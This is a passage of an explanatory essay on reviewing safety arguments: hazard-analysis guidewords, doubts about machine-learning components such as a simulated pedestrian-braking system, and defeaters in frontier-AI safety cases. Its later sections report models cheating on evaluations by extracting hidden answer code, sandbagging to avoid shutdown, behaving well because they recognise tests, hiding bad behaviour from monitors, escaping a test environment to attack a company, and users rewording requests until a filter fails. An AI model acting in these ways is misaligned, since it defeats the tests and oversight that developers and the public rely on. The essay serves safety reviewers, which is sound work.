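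5. Ask whether anything could plausibly make the doubt true. Engineers in one of Pumfrey's trials were confused about this, and he had to make clear that a deviation somebody can suggest need not exist.
6. Record the guidewords that had no sensible meaning too, and the reason for dismissing any doubt.

The last rule corresponds to what Pumfrey calls complete recording. Older HAZOP records listed only the hazardous deviations, but most studies now list every deviation the team discussed. This would help with the unread steps that the Assurance 2.0 software counts as agreed, because a reviewer who had to write something for each guideword could hardly leave a step unread. A bored reviewer could still write "not applicable" for all seven guidewords without considering them.

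Some elements deserve more effort than others. In a companion paper, Hawkins and Kelly discuss the factors that make a higher claim depend more on one sub-claim than on another. In the drone example, the monitor reads 90 per cent and the route uses 60, so the claim holds unless the monitor overstates the charge by 30 points or the route uses half as much again as the logs show. A monitor with an error of 30 points would be badly broken, and a pilot would probably have noticed, whereas a strong headwind and a heavier camera might well add half to the consumption. The claim therefore depends more on the consumption figure, and a reviewer with one hour should spend most of it there. A second monitor would make the consumption figure relatively more important still, because the claim would no longer rest on a single reading of the charge.

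### Which weaknesses of HAZOP carry over?

ASEMS Online lists HAZOP's dependence on the leader's skill and the team's knowledge as a disadvantage, although ICI had wanted a method that depended less on who took part. Guidewords applied to an argument have the same weakness. "Part of" led to the doubt about the landing software only because somebody knew that drones can land themselves when the battery runs low. A reviewer who didn't know this might have stopped at "part of the charge is missing".

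ASEMS Online also says that guidewords "ensure complete coverage of all possible problems", but Pumfrey writes that the deviations a team suggests will almost certainly exclude some that are possible. Pumfrey's view seems safer, particularly for arguments. Chemical engineers have used guidewords on pipes for decades, and "more flow" means roughly the same thing to all of them. Nobody has settled what "more" means for a strategy, so two reviewers could apply the same words to the same step and find different doubts.

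Guidewords also direct attention to one deviation at a time. ASEMS Online notes that HAZOP focuses on single failures and may need a fault tree to find combinations, though Pumfrey says teams are expected to consider other contributing factors when they work out the consequences. Checking deviations separately would miss the ageing battery on a cold day with a headwind. A reviewer might dismiss "less charge" because of the margin and then dismiss "more consumption" for the same reason, which counts the same margin twice.

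The method is also slow. The five people who tried SHARD on the aircraft subsystem spent two days on it, including half a day of practice, and finished seven data flows. In another trial, two researchers spent about 300 hours on a computer-assisted braking system and recorded 73 deviations, roughly four hours for each. They spent much of that time redesigning the system and repeating the analysis, so four hours is not a fair estimate of the time one deviation takes. Even so, applying seven guidewords to an argument with 100 elements would mean 700 checks.

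The braking trial is also the reason for reviewing one fixed version. The researchers found serious flaws in the design and continued as though the flaws had already been fixed, so their analysis matched no version of the design and contradicted itself in places. A safety argument is at least as easy to edit as a design, so the same thing could happen if its author rewrites claims during the review.

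People who knew the aircraft subsystem well struggled to look at it afresh and were reluctant to spend time on parts they considered fully documented. People who write a safety argument are likely to behave the same way. The researchers on the braking system tried working alone for part of the analysis and made less progress per hour than they did together, because they ran out of ideas or got stuck in detail. Two people seem to be enough for much of the work, and Pumfrey came to think that a full team was justified only for the higher levels of a design.

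Some evidence suggests that guidewords find real problems in designs. The aircraft trial confirmed a suspected hazard that the earlier hazard analysis had not described. In a trial on a partly finished design at British Aerospace Airbus, the analysis revealed a problem that the development team discovered only later, when testing the equipment on a rig. The analysis cost less than 4% as much as the redevelopment that followed. Pumfrey admits that this one find distorts the figures, and says the technique otherwise cost about as much as the alternatives.

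None of these trials was on a safety argument, and nobody appears to have published a controlled test comparing reviewers who use guidewords on one with reviewers who don't. The closest is Pumfrey's comparison of SHARD with the earlier analysis of the aircraft subsystem. For the few flows examined, SHARD found all the safety-related failures that the earlier analysis had found, but some of the same people had worked on both, so they already knew many of the answers.

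## Which doubts are typical of arguments about machine-learning components?

Nobody can write down rules for recognising a person in a photograph, so the makers of a pedestrian detector collect images, label the ones that contain people, and let a program adjust millions of numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. The result is a model, which is called a machine-learning component when it is built into a larger system. A reviewer can learn almost nothing from reading the model's numbers, so a safety argument about the component relies on the requirements, the data, the tests and the safeguards around it.

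Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with a standard argument, which developers fill in with their own evidence. A reviewer can turn most of the instructions into doubts by negating them. For example, the instruction to hide the final test data from whoever trains the model gives the defeater "unless the developers saw the test data". AMLAS mainly covers models that developers train once, on labelled data, before use. Its standard argument also assumes that the safety requirements handed down from the whole system are right, so a reviewer has to look for support for that assumption elsewhere in the safety case.

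Borg, Henriksson and colleagues followed this guidance in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) and published the resulting safety case with its code and data. SMIRK is an emergency brake for a simulated car. A radar finds an object ahead and calculates the time to collision. If that is under four seconds, a detector looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, a second model, an anomaly detector, checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data, and a few rules check that the result is physically plausible (for example, that the pedestrian isn't in mid-air). The car brakes only if all these checks pass. The team identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and "ghost braking" for something that isn't one.

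### What does the detector have to recognise?

SMIRK's operating domain is deliberately small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, on a clear day with the sun overhead and no other traffic, and meets at most one pedestrian, who is upright. A small domain makes a complete argument possible, but it leaves doubts about what keeps the car inside the domain, such as "unless the driver is still on the road at dusk".

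At first the anomaly detector examined the whole image, and it showed promise at detecting nightfall and heavy fog. But it couldn't tell a simple object from a pedestrian, because the background outweighed the difference. Borg and colleagues then gave it only the part of the image around the detected object, which made it better at preventing ghost braking but probably worse at detecting nightfall. It also runs only after the pedestrian detector has reported a pedestrian, so it can't help when that detector misses someone in the dark.

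Safety requirements can have gaps too. AMLAS starts from these requirements, but Molloy and McDermid (2022) write in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* that they know of no analysis method for finding them, so they adapted HAZOP. SHARD's guidewords suit simple values better than camera images, so they used the original HAZOP words and added "intermittent", for an object that the system detects, loses and detects again. Applied to a pedestrian detector, "no" gives a missed person, "as well as" a person who isn't there, and "other than" a person whom the system misclassifies as street furniture.

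They illustrate "late" and "intermittent" with the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving Uber test car hit in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The software recognised only 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. It had repeatedly changed its classification of her, each time discarding the record of her movement, so at one point it predicted that she would move along the turning lanes instead of across the road. Requiring the detector to be right in 99 per cent of images wouldn't cover this. The defeater is "unless a change of label wipes out the object's track", and finding it requires knowing what the rest of the software does with the detector's output.

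Some deviations do no harm. A Tesla that displayed a cloud formation as a crossing truck was probably in no danger, according to Molloy and McDermid, since the displayed truck would vanish as the car drove on. Another Tesla misidentified the moon as an amber traffic light, which is more worrying because a car that slows down for no visible reason may be hit from behind.

### Doubts about the data

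AMLAS calls for data that is relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, and a reviewer can negate each of these.

Data is relevant if it matches the conditions of use. For example, images from a camera mounted higher than the car's own would not be relevant. SMIRK's images all come from a simulator, and Borg and colleagues say they have not systematically analysed how their safety case would carry over to a real car.

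A data set is harder to make complete when conditions combine. Hawkins and colleagues take the example of a system that recognises 43 kinds of road sign, at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather, with eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. A data set could have plenty of images from early morning, plenty in light rain and plenty with half the sign hidden, but none of a 40 mph sign with all three. It is useful to ask which combinations have no images, and why that is acceptable.

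Their example of poor balance is a model from the AI company DeepMind for detecting acute kidney failure. Men made up 93.6 per cent of the patients in its training data, so good overall results were weak evidence that it worked well for women.

Labels can be wrong even when experts supply them. One study cited in the AMLAS guidance labelled eye scans in two ways, first by a majority vote of three retinal specialists and then by having the same specialists resolve their disagreements. The same model made 30 per cent fewer errors with the second set of labels. Wrong labels can also make a model look better than it is. If the people who label the test images overlook pedestrians in dark corners, the test does not count it as an error when a detector overlooks them too.

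SMIRK's labels come from the simulator, so mistakes of that kind are unlikely, but a simulated road contains only what somebody puts there. Almost the only object in the training images that a detector could confuse with a pedestrian was a cylinder, and the detector went on to mistake some cones, spheres and pyramids for people. Real roadsides also have bins, signposts and dogs. Borg and colleagues regard how to specify such negative examples for simulated data as an open question.

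### Leakage

Leakage means that information about the test data gets into training, so the test score overstates how well the model performs on new data. With video, the usual cause is that neighbouring frames are almost identical. If somebody shuffles the frames and puts every fifth one in the test set, the model trains on near-copies of the test frames.

The SMIRK team kept the frames of each sequence together when dividing the development data. They also assigned each of the simulator's eight human figures to only one of three data sets (development, internal testing and final verification), and engineers who had no part in training the model ran the verification. These are good precautions against leakage between training and test data. But every figure walks through the same 616 scripted scenarios, and the scenery hardly varies apart from moving clouds. The verification images therefore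 show new people, but their movements and surroundings were already in the training data. A high score is much stronger evidence that the detector copes with new clothes and faces than that it copes with a new road.

Leakage can also happen gradually, over successive versions of a model. A developer who learns which verification images the model failed on can train a new version that gets those images right without fixing the general weakness behind the failures. Hawkins and colleagues therefore want these details kept from developers. A reviewer can ask how many earlier versions have failed on the same verification data.

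### What can a 99 per cent average hide?

Suppose a detector finds 99 per cent of pedestrians in a large test, and 2 per cent of the test cases are at night. It could be finding only 70 per cent of people at night, provided that it finds 99.6 per cent of the others:

0.98 × 99.6 + 0.02 × 70 = 99.0

Of 10,000 pedestrians, the detector encounters 200 at night and misses 60 of them. It misses about 39 of the other 9,800. Pedestrians at night therefore make up 2 per cent of the total but about 60 per cent of the misses, and the detector is about 75 times as likely to miss a pedestrian at night as one by day. The average miss rate would still be about 1 per cent if the detector missed half of the pedestrians at night and none by day.

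A small test makes this harder to notice. With 500 cases in the same proportions, only ten are at night. On average, the detector would miss about three of those and two of the others, and a team could easily attribute these five misses to chance.

The remedy is to ask for a separate score on each subset of the images that matters, usually called a slice. Borg and colleagues report scores for several, including slices by distance, walking speed, sex and whether the pedestrian is a child. The detector did worst on a slice they call occluded pedestrians, which made up 0.5 per cent of the verification images. It found 84 per cent of these pedestrians, against 97.9 per cent overall. "Occluded" here means the pedestrian touches the edge of the picture, so the test does not include people half hidden behind a parked van. The detector missed 165 people in this slice and 165 within 50 metres of the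 car. These are probably the same images. If so, nearly every close-range miss happened as somebody entered or left the camera's view.

### Scores that don't measure harm

The SMIRK team counted a detection as correct if the area shared by the detector's box and the true box was at least 0.5 of the total area the two boxes covered. In one of their examples this ratio is 0.3, so the detection counts as a false positive, although the box contains part of a real pedestrian and braking would have been right.

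Other errors do more harm than the score indicates. Hawkins and colleagues point out that reading a 40 mph sign as 30 is much less serious than reading it as 70, though each counts as one error. SMIRK's requirements allow the detector to miss pedestrians in up to 7 per cent of images within 50 metres. The detector could meet that requirement by missing each person in an occasional frame, which hardly matters, or by never detecting seven people in every hundred.

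The team therefore added a requirement that, in 99 per cent of sequences of five consecutive images, the detector miss a pedestrian no more than once. This allows two or more misses in 1 per cent of sequences, but the pass mark in the results allows them in 3 per cent. On the verification data, the detector with its anomaly check had two or more misses in 2.3 per cent of sequences, so it met the pass mark but not the original requirement. One of the two limits may just be a mistake. Even so, a reviewer who compares the requirements with the pass marks will find the mismatch in a few minutes, without knowing anything about machine learning.

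### Small changes and misplaced confidence

A detector can find a person in one image and miss the same person when the image is slightly darker. The defeater is "unless a smear on the lens or a knocked camera makes the detector miss people it used to find". To check for it, a tester takes images that the detector gets right and alters them step by step until it fails. In a medical example from AMLAS, the developers of a cancer classifier must allow for X-ray images rotated by up to 15 degrees, so they make copies rotated in one-degree steps. If the developers train and test on the same alterations, the result covers only the alterations they thought of.

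SMIRK's robustness requirements deal mainly with the pedestrian's pose, size and appearance. Its operating domain excludes dirt on the sensors. It also excludes deliberate attacks, following the road-vehicle safety standard SOTIF. Borg and colleagues plan to study attacks later.

Models often output a confidence with each result, for example 93 per cent that an object is a pedestrian. Molloy and McDermid warn that such figures often have no sound statistical basis and that models tend to be overconfident about inputs that were rare in training. A reviewer can ask for all the detections with a confidence near 93 per cent and check whether about 93 per cent of them were right. The reviewer has to check night images separately, because a few hundred overconfident night detections would not show in the average.

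The level of reported certainty at which the software acts also matters. The SMIRK developers set this threshold at 0.448 so that the detector would raise no more than about one false alarm per 1,000 images on part of the development data. On the two later data sets, the detector raised about four and two per 1,000, and the team relied on the anomaly detector to reduce the number.

### A monitor that rejected a road worker

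A runtime monitor watches a component while it operates and intervenes when something looks wrong. SMIRK's anomaly detector is one example. On the internal test data, it cut false positives within 80 metres from 444 to 13 and increased missed pedestrians only from 173 to 193.

On the verification data it cut false positives from 330 to 23, but missed pedestrians rose from 210 to 2,972, because it rejected nine correct detections for every false one. All the additional misses were within 50 metres of the car, where the system still met its requirement, with 3.2 per cent missed against a limit of 7.

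Broken down by slice, misses rose by 13 for women, 203 for children and 2,546 for men. The only adult man in the verification data is a construction worker, while the men in the training data wear casual or business clothes. The most likely explanation is that the monitor treated his work clothes as an anomaly. Borg and colleagues single out children as the most troublesome slice, but most of the missed children were more than 80 metres away, outside the operating domain.

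When SMIRK's monitor rejects an object as an anomaly, the car doesn't brake for it, and the object stays rejected for the rest of the encounter. This is sensible if the object is a traffic cone, but dangerous if the monitor has wrongly rejected a road worker. The car did brake in time in the four system tests with a road worker, so the problem doesn't arise on every approach. The monitor is also switched off for objects closer than 10 metres, where the team found it unreliable, so it doesn't protect against ghost braking at that range.

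A reviewer therefore needs each monitor's catch rate and false-rejection rate for every slice, and a description of what the system does after a rejection.

### Do two detectors share a blind spot?

A developer may answer these doubts by adding a second detector. If each one misses 1 per cent of pedestrians and their errors are independent, both miss the same person once in 10,000 cases. But suppose both learned from the same images and have the weakness described above, missing 30 per cent at night and 0.4 per cent otherwise. The chance that both miss is then:

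0.02 × 0.3² + 0.98 × 0.004² ≈ 0.0018

That is 18 in 10,000, even though the calculation treats their errors on any given night as unrelated. If they miss exactly the same people at night, the figure is at least 60 in 10,000. For redundancy, Yuan and Kelly asked whether each duplicate has a different design. Different designs aren't enough for models that share training images, labels or a camera.

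AMLAS lets developers ease the requirements on a learned component if non-learned components back it up. A doubt about whether the backup is independent of the learned component can therefore undermine the requirement itself, because the developers may have relied on the backup when they set it.

SMIRK's camera-based detector examines only objects that the radar has found, and the car brakes only if both agree, so the system misses a pedestrian whenever either sensor does. If each independently missed 1 per cent of pedestrians, the system would miss nearly 2 per cent. Requiring agreement reduces ghost braking but makes missed pedestrians more likely, so the reviewer has to ask which hazard the redundancy is meant to address.

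The driver is also a backup. Borg and colleagues rate a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can brake. This is the assumption behind Koopman and colleagues' controllability pitfall, though cars with SMIRK do have a driver. Molloy and McDermid doubt that people can predict when such a system will fail, especially when an over-the-air update can change its behaviour overnight.

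### Testing the whole car

The SMIRK team ran 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of values occurred together at least once. The car braked in all 25 and hit the pedestrian in two. The requirement was to brake when a collision is imminent, so the two collisions didn't violate it.

In one of the two, the pedestrian started 15 metres away and the car slowed from 11 to 3 metres per second, a reasonable result for such a short distance. In the other, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, which hit her at 15.99. At those speeds they meet after about a second. A car braking hard on a dry road loses roughly 7 metres per second in that time, so the braking seems to have started late or had almost no effect. The reported delay between the radar's first warning and the braking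 was zero in every test, but that figure doesn't include any delay in the warning itself. The team also gave every pedestrian the same radar signature and acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the results. "Unless the radar reports a close pedestrian late" is a defeater that somebody could check in the simulator's logs.

### After retraining

Test results apply only to the version of the model that was tested. An engineer who fixes ordinary software can sometimes show that the change affects only one function. Retraining, however, may change all of a model's parameters, and Hawkins and colleagues note that it is hard even to work out how to change a model to fix a problem found in testing. A detector retrained to work better at night may get worse at detecting children by day.

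A reviewer should expect the team to rerun the stored images on the new version, which takes little effort. A list of the pedestrians whom the old version found and the new one misses is more useful than a comparison of averages, because both versions can score 99 per cent and miss different people. Nobody can replay the miles driven in road testing, and the fly-fix-fly pitfall described by Koopman and colleagues applies after every retraining. The team also needs new verification images to replace those that prompted the retraining, because they are no longer unseen.

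The evidence can also go out of date while the model stays the same. Gohar and colleagues list this as data drift. It might affect a pedestrian detector if electric scooters arrived in a town after the developers collected their images.

### Other lists of doubts

Several other lists cover similar doubts, and each suits a different job. UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products such as driverless vehicles, requires a safety case but doesn't prescribe the product's design. Much of it consists of prompts (topics the safety case must address or justify omitting) and pitfalls (common mistakes in handling those topics). A reviewer goes through the prompts and looks for the part of the argument that addresses each one. This checks for omissions across the whole product and its working life, so it works well alongside AMLAS, which Hawkins and colleagues say developers shouldn't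 use without system-level standards.

The pitfalls that Koopman and colleagues collected are more useful when a reviewer already has an argument to judge. They include arguments such as "we have fixed every failure we found" and "the driver will take over", and a reviewer who recognises one knows which objection to raise.

Researchers on deep neural networks, the type of model used in most camera systems, have also published lists of "safety concerns", which pair technical causes of failure with ways to reduce them. One such list, published by Willers and others in 2020 and cited by Borg and colleagues, covers automotive perception. A reviewer can use these lists to see what could make a model fail and what the developers might have done about it. Willers and others consider it an open question how to decide whether a safety case has covered a concern well enough, and they stress that accuracy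 scores alone can't establish safety.

### The battery claim with a learned model

Machine learning can be used in the drone's battery argument too. Suppose the operator replaces the figure from the flight logs with a model trained on those logs, which predicts how much charge today's flight will use from the route, the load and the weather forecast. The model predicts 60 per cent. Most of the doubts about the pedestrian detector have a counterpart here.

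| Stage | Pedestrian detector | Model that predicts battery use |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | Unless somebody drives at dusk | Unless today is colder than any day in the logs |
| Coverage of the data | Unless no training image shows a road worker | Unless the logs include no flights near tall buildings, which change the local wind |
| Labels | Unless the labellers overlooked people in the dark | Unless a badly calibrated monitor recorded the charge used |
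| Leakage | Unless frames of one video are in both the training and test data | Unless the test flights repeat training flights from the same afternoon |
| Average score | Unless it finds only 70 per cent of people at night | Unless its errors are large on the windiest 2 per cent of days |
| Metric | Unless all the misses fall on the same few people | Unless predictions that are too high cancel out those that are too low |
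| Small changes | Unless a smear on the lens hides a pedestrian | Unless slightly more wind in the forecast changes the answer a lot |
| Confidence | Unless it is just as sure about images unlike any in training | Unless it reports "60, give or take 2" for a route it has never seen |
| Monitor | Unless the monitor rejects real pedestrians | Unless the low-battery warning relies on the same faulty reading |
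| Redundancy | Unless the second detector learned from the same images | Unless the backup model learned from the same logs |
| Retraining | Unless the test report is for an earlier version | Unless the operator retrained the model last week and kept the old test report |

The metric row matters most for this claim. A prediction that is too high only keeps the drone on the ground, while one that is too low can bring it down. An average error of zero therefore doesn't show that the predictions are safe. The operator needs to know how often the model underestimates by more than the 30-point margin. The training logs won't show this if they leave out the flights that pilots cut short.

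## Which doubts are typical of safety cases for frontier AI models?

SMIRK's developers could describe its operating domain in a few lines: a country road, a clear day, at most one pedestrian. Nobody can describe the operating domain of a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) so briefly. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an early safety case for such a model and assumes that many users can interact with the model in an open-ended way. Developers can't test every condition of use, so they usually argue that the model won't cause a specific serious harm.

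Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, distinguish three ways to argue this:

- Inability: the model can't do the harmful thing, even without safeguards.
- Control: the model can't do it given the safeguards around it.
- Trustworthiness: the model could do it but will reliably behave acceptably.

A reviewer should find out early which of these the author means, because the same test result can support one and be useless for another. If a model refuses to write an attack program, that is some evidence about its behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the model could write one.

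### The battery claim turned round

An inability argument is like the drone's battery claim in reverse. Suppose the manager of an airfield 12 kilometres away asks whether the drone could reach the runway. The operator replies that its battery doesn't hold enough charge. The operator's evidence is a flight in which a pilot started with a full charge and flew the drone until it landed itself after 8 kilometres.

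The dangerous errors here make the charge look smaller than it was, whereas for the original claim they made it look larger. The landing software kept back 20 per cent of the charge, so with the software off the drone would have flown 10 kilometres. The battery had also lost a fifth of its capacity, and with a new one as well the drone would fly 12.5 kilometres, which is past the runway. The test was accurate, but the claim is false if someone turns off the software and replaces the battery.

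### The cyber-inability template

Goemans and colleagues apply the inability argument to cyberattacks. Their claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and they support it in four steps:

1. They divide attacks into conventional and novel ones. Nobody can test for attacks that don't exist yet, so for those the developer relies on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline.
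2. For conventional attacks they describe risk models, each made up of an attacker, a method and a target. In their example, a person without technical skills looks for weaknesses in critical national infrastructure and exploits them. The developer claims that the model wouldn't raise this person to the level of the next tier, a "cybersecurity apprentice".
3. They choose proxy tasks, which are tests that stand in for the real attack. Theirs are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system.
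4. They run the tests, either automatically or with people using the model, and check that the scores stay below a threshold.

The developer has to test at least the "easiest" risk models, those that need the least sophisticated capabilities. Goemans and colleagues reason that an AI model that can't help with these is unlikely to be a serious concern in the others. That is doubtful if the model's abilities are uneven, since it could teach a beginner poorly and still save an expert weeks of tedious work.

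The table lists the typical doubts. Most come from the template, which names eight defeaters. The last column gives a comparable doubt about the drone.

| Defeater | Question that exposes it | Counterpart for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Unless the testers didn't get the best out of the model | What did they try, and were the scores still rising when they stopped? | Unless the pilot left the landing software on |
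| Unless the tasks are a poor stand-in for the real harm | Do people who are good at the real thing do well on these tasks? | Unless the pilot flew into the wind and the airfield lies downwind |
| Unless the evaluators chose tasks the model would fail | Who chose the tasks, and what did they gain from a low score? | Unless the pilot picked the windiest day of the month |
| Unless the threshold is too high | How did people at each level of skill score, and how hard did they try? | Unless the airfield is nearer than 12 kilometres |
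| Unless a low total hides one strong skill | What was the best result on any one kind of task? | Unless the average of ten flights hides a very long one |
| Unless leaked answers distorted the scores | Who could have seen the answers, and how did the testers count those runs? | Unless the log counts a flight with a forbidden short cut as a failure |
| Unless the model underperformed on purpose | What shows its ability apart from its own scores? | None for the battery, though the pilot could do it |
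| Unless somebody adds capability after the test | Which tools, data or training could a user add? | Unless the operator buys a new battery |

### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. A model that answers a plain question poorly may succeed with a web browser, software that lets it work through a task in steps, or further training on examples. To account for attackers with advanced skills, Goemans and colleagues want testers to use the best methods known and to stop only when the remaining failures are genuine and more effort brings little improvement. They also want independent reviewers to read the transcripts.

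Even so, some attackers may have better methods that they keep secret. A state could train the model on a private database of software weaknesses that the testers have never seen. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the threshold conservatively, so that a modest improvement after the test doesn't matter. But it is hard to know how much improvement to allow for. Two ordinary changes, for example, increased the drone's range by 56 per cent.

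### Tasks that stand in for the harm

Capture-the-flag challenges are popular partly because a computer can mark them. To connect them with real attacks, a developer can ask experts or run experiments in which people of different skill levels attempt the same tasks. But Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be less determined than real attackers, which limits what such experiments show. They also note that evaluators under commercial pressure may prefer tasks on which the model does badly.

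The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case illustrates how support can weaken between the tests and the claim about deployment. Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. It tested the model for stealth and for situational awareness, roughly the ability to understand and use facts about its own circumstances. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* rates the results as moderate support for the claim that the model does badly on these tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the abilities that matter in deployment. The reviewers gave no numbers because the probabilities would have been too subjective and the tests overlapped.

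### When the score depends on how testers count cheating

The template's eight defeaters don't include leaked answers, which can make a capable model look incapable. If the people who set the human baseline had found solutions online, for example, the threshold would be too high and a capable model could stay below it. Leaks to the model itself raise its score, which is the safe direction for an inability argument because the argument needs a low score. They were dangerous in the previous section because the pedestrian detector needed a high one.

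A test result can also depend on how testers treat a leak. METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted runs with cheating.

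| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

Suppose an inability argument needed the horizon to be under 24 hours. The first estimate would meet that requirement, although its interval extends to 40 hours, and the other two wouldn't. Counting cheating as failure is the lenient choice for this argument, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task properly. Discarding the runs isn't a good solution either, because it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

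METR treats none of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still judged that the model's software and research skills were not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgement may well be right, but a safety case that used it would depend on the developer's own figures and an extrapolation, so a reviewer should look for defeaters in both. METR also discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post, and says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

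The result also counts against an assumption in the template. Goemans and colleagues assume, without evidence, that a model's score can understate its ability in two main ways, weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance. GPT-5.6 Sol's result looks like a third way, since the model seems to have been trying to score well and the testers recorded failures because of how it tried.

### Underperforming on purpose

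A model might deliberately underperform in a test, for example to avoid being shut down. This is called sandbagging. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. That judgement needs to be reassessed, because METR has since observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. A model would need to reason this way to sandbag, though such reasoning is not evidence of sandbagging.

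A weak model and a sandbagging one can both score low, so the template has testers train the model further on worked examples of the dangerous task. The theory is that a model hiding an ability would show a sudden jump in capability during this training. This test could fail if the examples are poor, or if the model can't learn the method they show but could succeed with one the testers didn't think of. Google DeepMind's reviewers listed the lack of proof against sandbagging among their main objections.

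### After the test

A claim of inability must also hold in the future. The template requires the developer to withdraw the model if a new kind of attack appears, and two of the eight defeaters concern this step. The harm may occur before monitoring catches it, and companies have strong reasons not to shut down a product. If the developer has published the model for anyone to copy, nobody can withdraw it.

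Google DeepMind limited its safety case to the tested model and its immediate successors within four months. The reviewers objected that the end of that period was not tied to anything measurable. They also pointed out that situational awareness, and the planning and creativity that stealth requires, make a model more useful, so the developer would spend those months trying to improve the abilities that the safety case relied on the model lacking. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a safety case in other industries as a document that engineers keep developing until the system goes out of service. Such a document would suit a claim like Google DeepMind's better than a report written once.

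### Arguments from safeguards

Once a model can do the harmful thing, the developer has to argue that something stops it, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, a monitor that checks the model's actions, or a rule about who may use it.

| Defeater | Question that exposes it |
|---|---|
| Unless a persistent user gets through | How many attempts did the testers make, and how much time did they have? |
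| Unless the layers share a weakness | Which single failure would disable two of them? |
| Unless some users reach the model another way | Who has a copy or a version without the safeguards? |
| Unless the harm happens before anybody can respond | How long does it take from the first alert to a shutdown? |
| Unless the people who check alerts have stopped reading them | How many alerts does each person see in a day, and how many do they dismiss? |
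| Unless staff use the model where the rules forbid it | How would anybody find out? |
| Unless the company is unwilling to switch it off | Who can do it, and what would it cost them? |

The first doubt is easy to underestimate. Suppose a filter blocks 99 per cent of harmful requests, and a user rewords the same request 100 times. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is:

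1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

In practice the attempts aren't independent, and a user who learns from each refusal should do better than this. The calculation for 300 passed tests assumed that testers draw cases in the same proportions as real use. A person attacking a filter looks for its weak spots, so tests on typical requests give little evidence of what that person will find.

Developers usually reply that they have several layers of protection. After its models got out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it should not rely on isolation alone. But as with the two pedestrian detectors, a reviewer has to ask whether the layers could fail in the same cases.

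Some inability arguments also rely on safeguards. Google DeepMind reasoned that a company's ordinary oversight stops human employees from causing severe harm unless they are extremely skilled at hiding it, so a model would need "top human-level stealth" to cause such harm. The reviewers noted that this relies on human oversight, which belongs in a control argument. They found no worked examples or threat models to support the premise, and they found two counterexamples. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In both cases, employees had access to a sensitive system and the normal checks failed, although nobody was hiding anything.

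The comparison with employees is also weak in other ways. Many copies of a model can make the same mistake at once, and they can produce more work than people can check. According to the safety case, a model also needs both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm, so the developer had to show only that one was missing. The reviewers doubted this too, because someone could put the relevant facts in the instructions of a model that lacks situational awareness. They recommended that the developer show that both are missing.

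### Arguments from reliable behaviour

The third kind of argument relies on the model itself to behave well. Its evidence is mostly good behaviour in tests, and the main doubt is whether the model would behave the same way elsewhere.

| Defeater | Question that exposes it |
|---|---|
| Unless the model behaves well because it recognises the test | How often does it show signs of this, and does it behave differently when it does? |
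| Unless real tasks last longer than the tests | How long was the longest test, and how long is the longest real task? |
| Unless training removed the signs of bad behaviour and left the behaviour | Did the developer train the model on the same signals that its monitors read? |
| Unless the new version behaves worse than the old one | Which version did the testers use? |
| Unless "acceptable" leaves something out | May the model act without asking, and who decided that? |

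Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that signs that a model knew it was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during one training run. A developer might respond by discarding the affected tests. If a model behaves well in 1,000 tests but shows such signs in 206 of them, discarding those leaves 794, and by the rule of thumb for failure-free tests the upper bound on its failure rate rises only from about 0.3 to 0.38 per cent. But this calculation assumes that the model didn't recognise the remaining 794 as tests, and it may have recognised some without showing signs.

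METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol raises a similar problem. The model's bad behaviour was fairly overt, and OpenAI noticed and reported it, which gave METR some reassurance that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour. But METR could become more worried if later models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR considers it a good sign that OpenAI doesn't train on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, because such training would put pressure on the model to hide its intentions.

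Tests may also miss failures that appear when a model works on long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work on its own for long periods. When staff used it, OpenAI saw failures that its existing tests had not captured. It paused access, wrote new tests based on those failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. The new tests are an improvement, but they cover failures that staff had already seen and may miss others.

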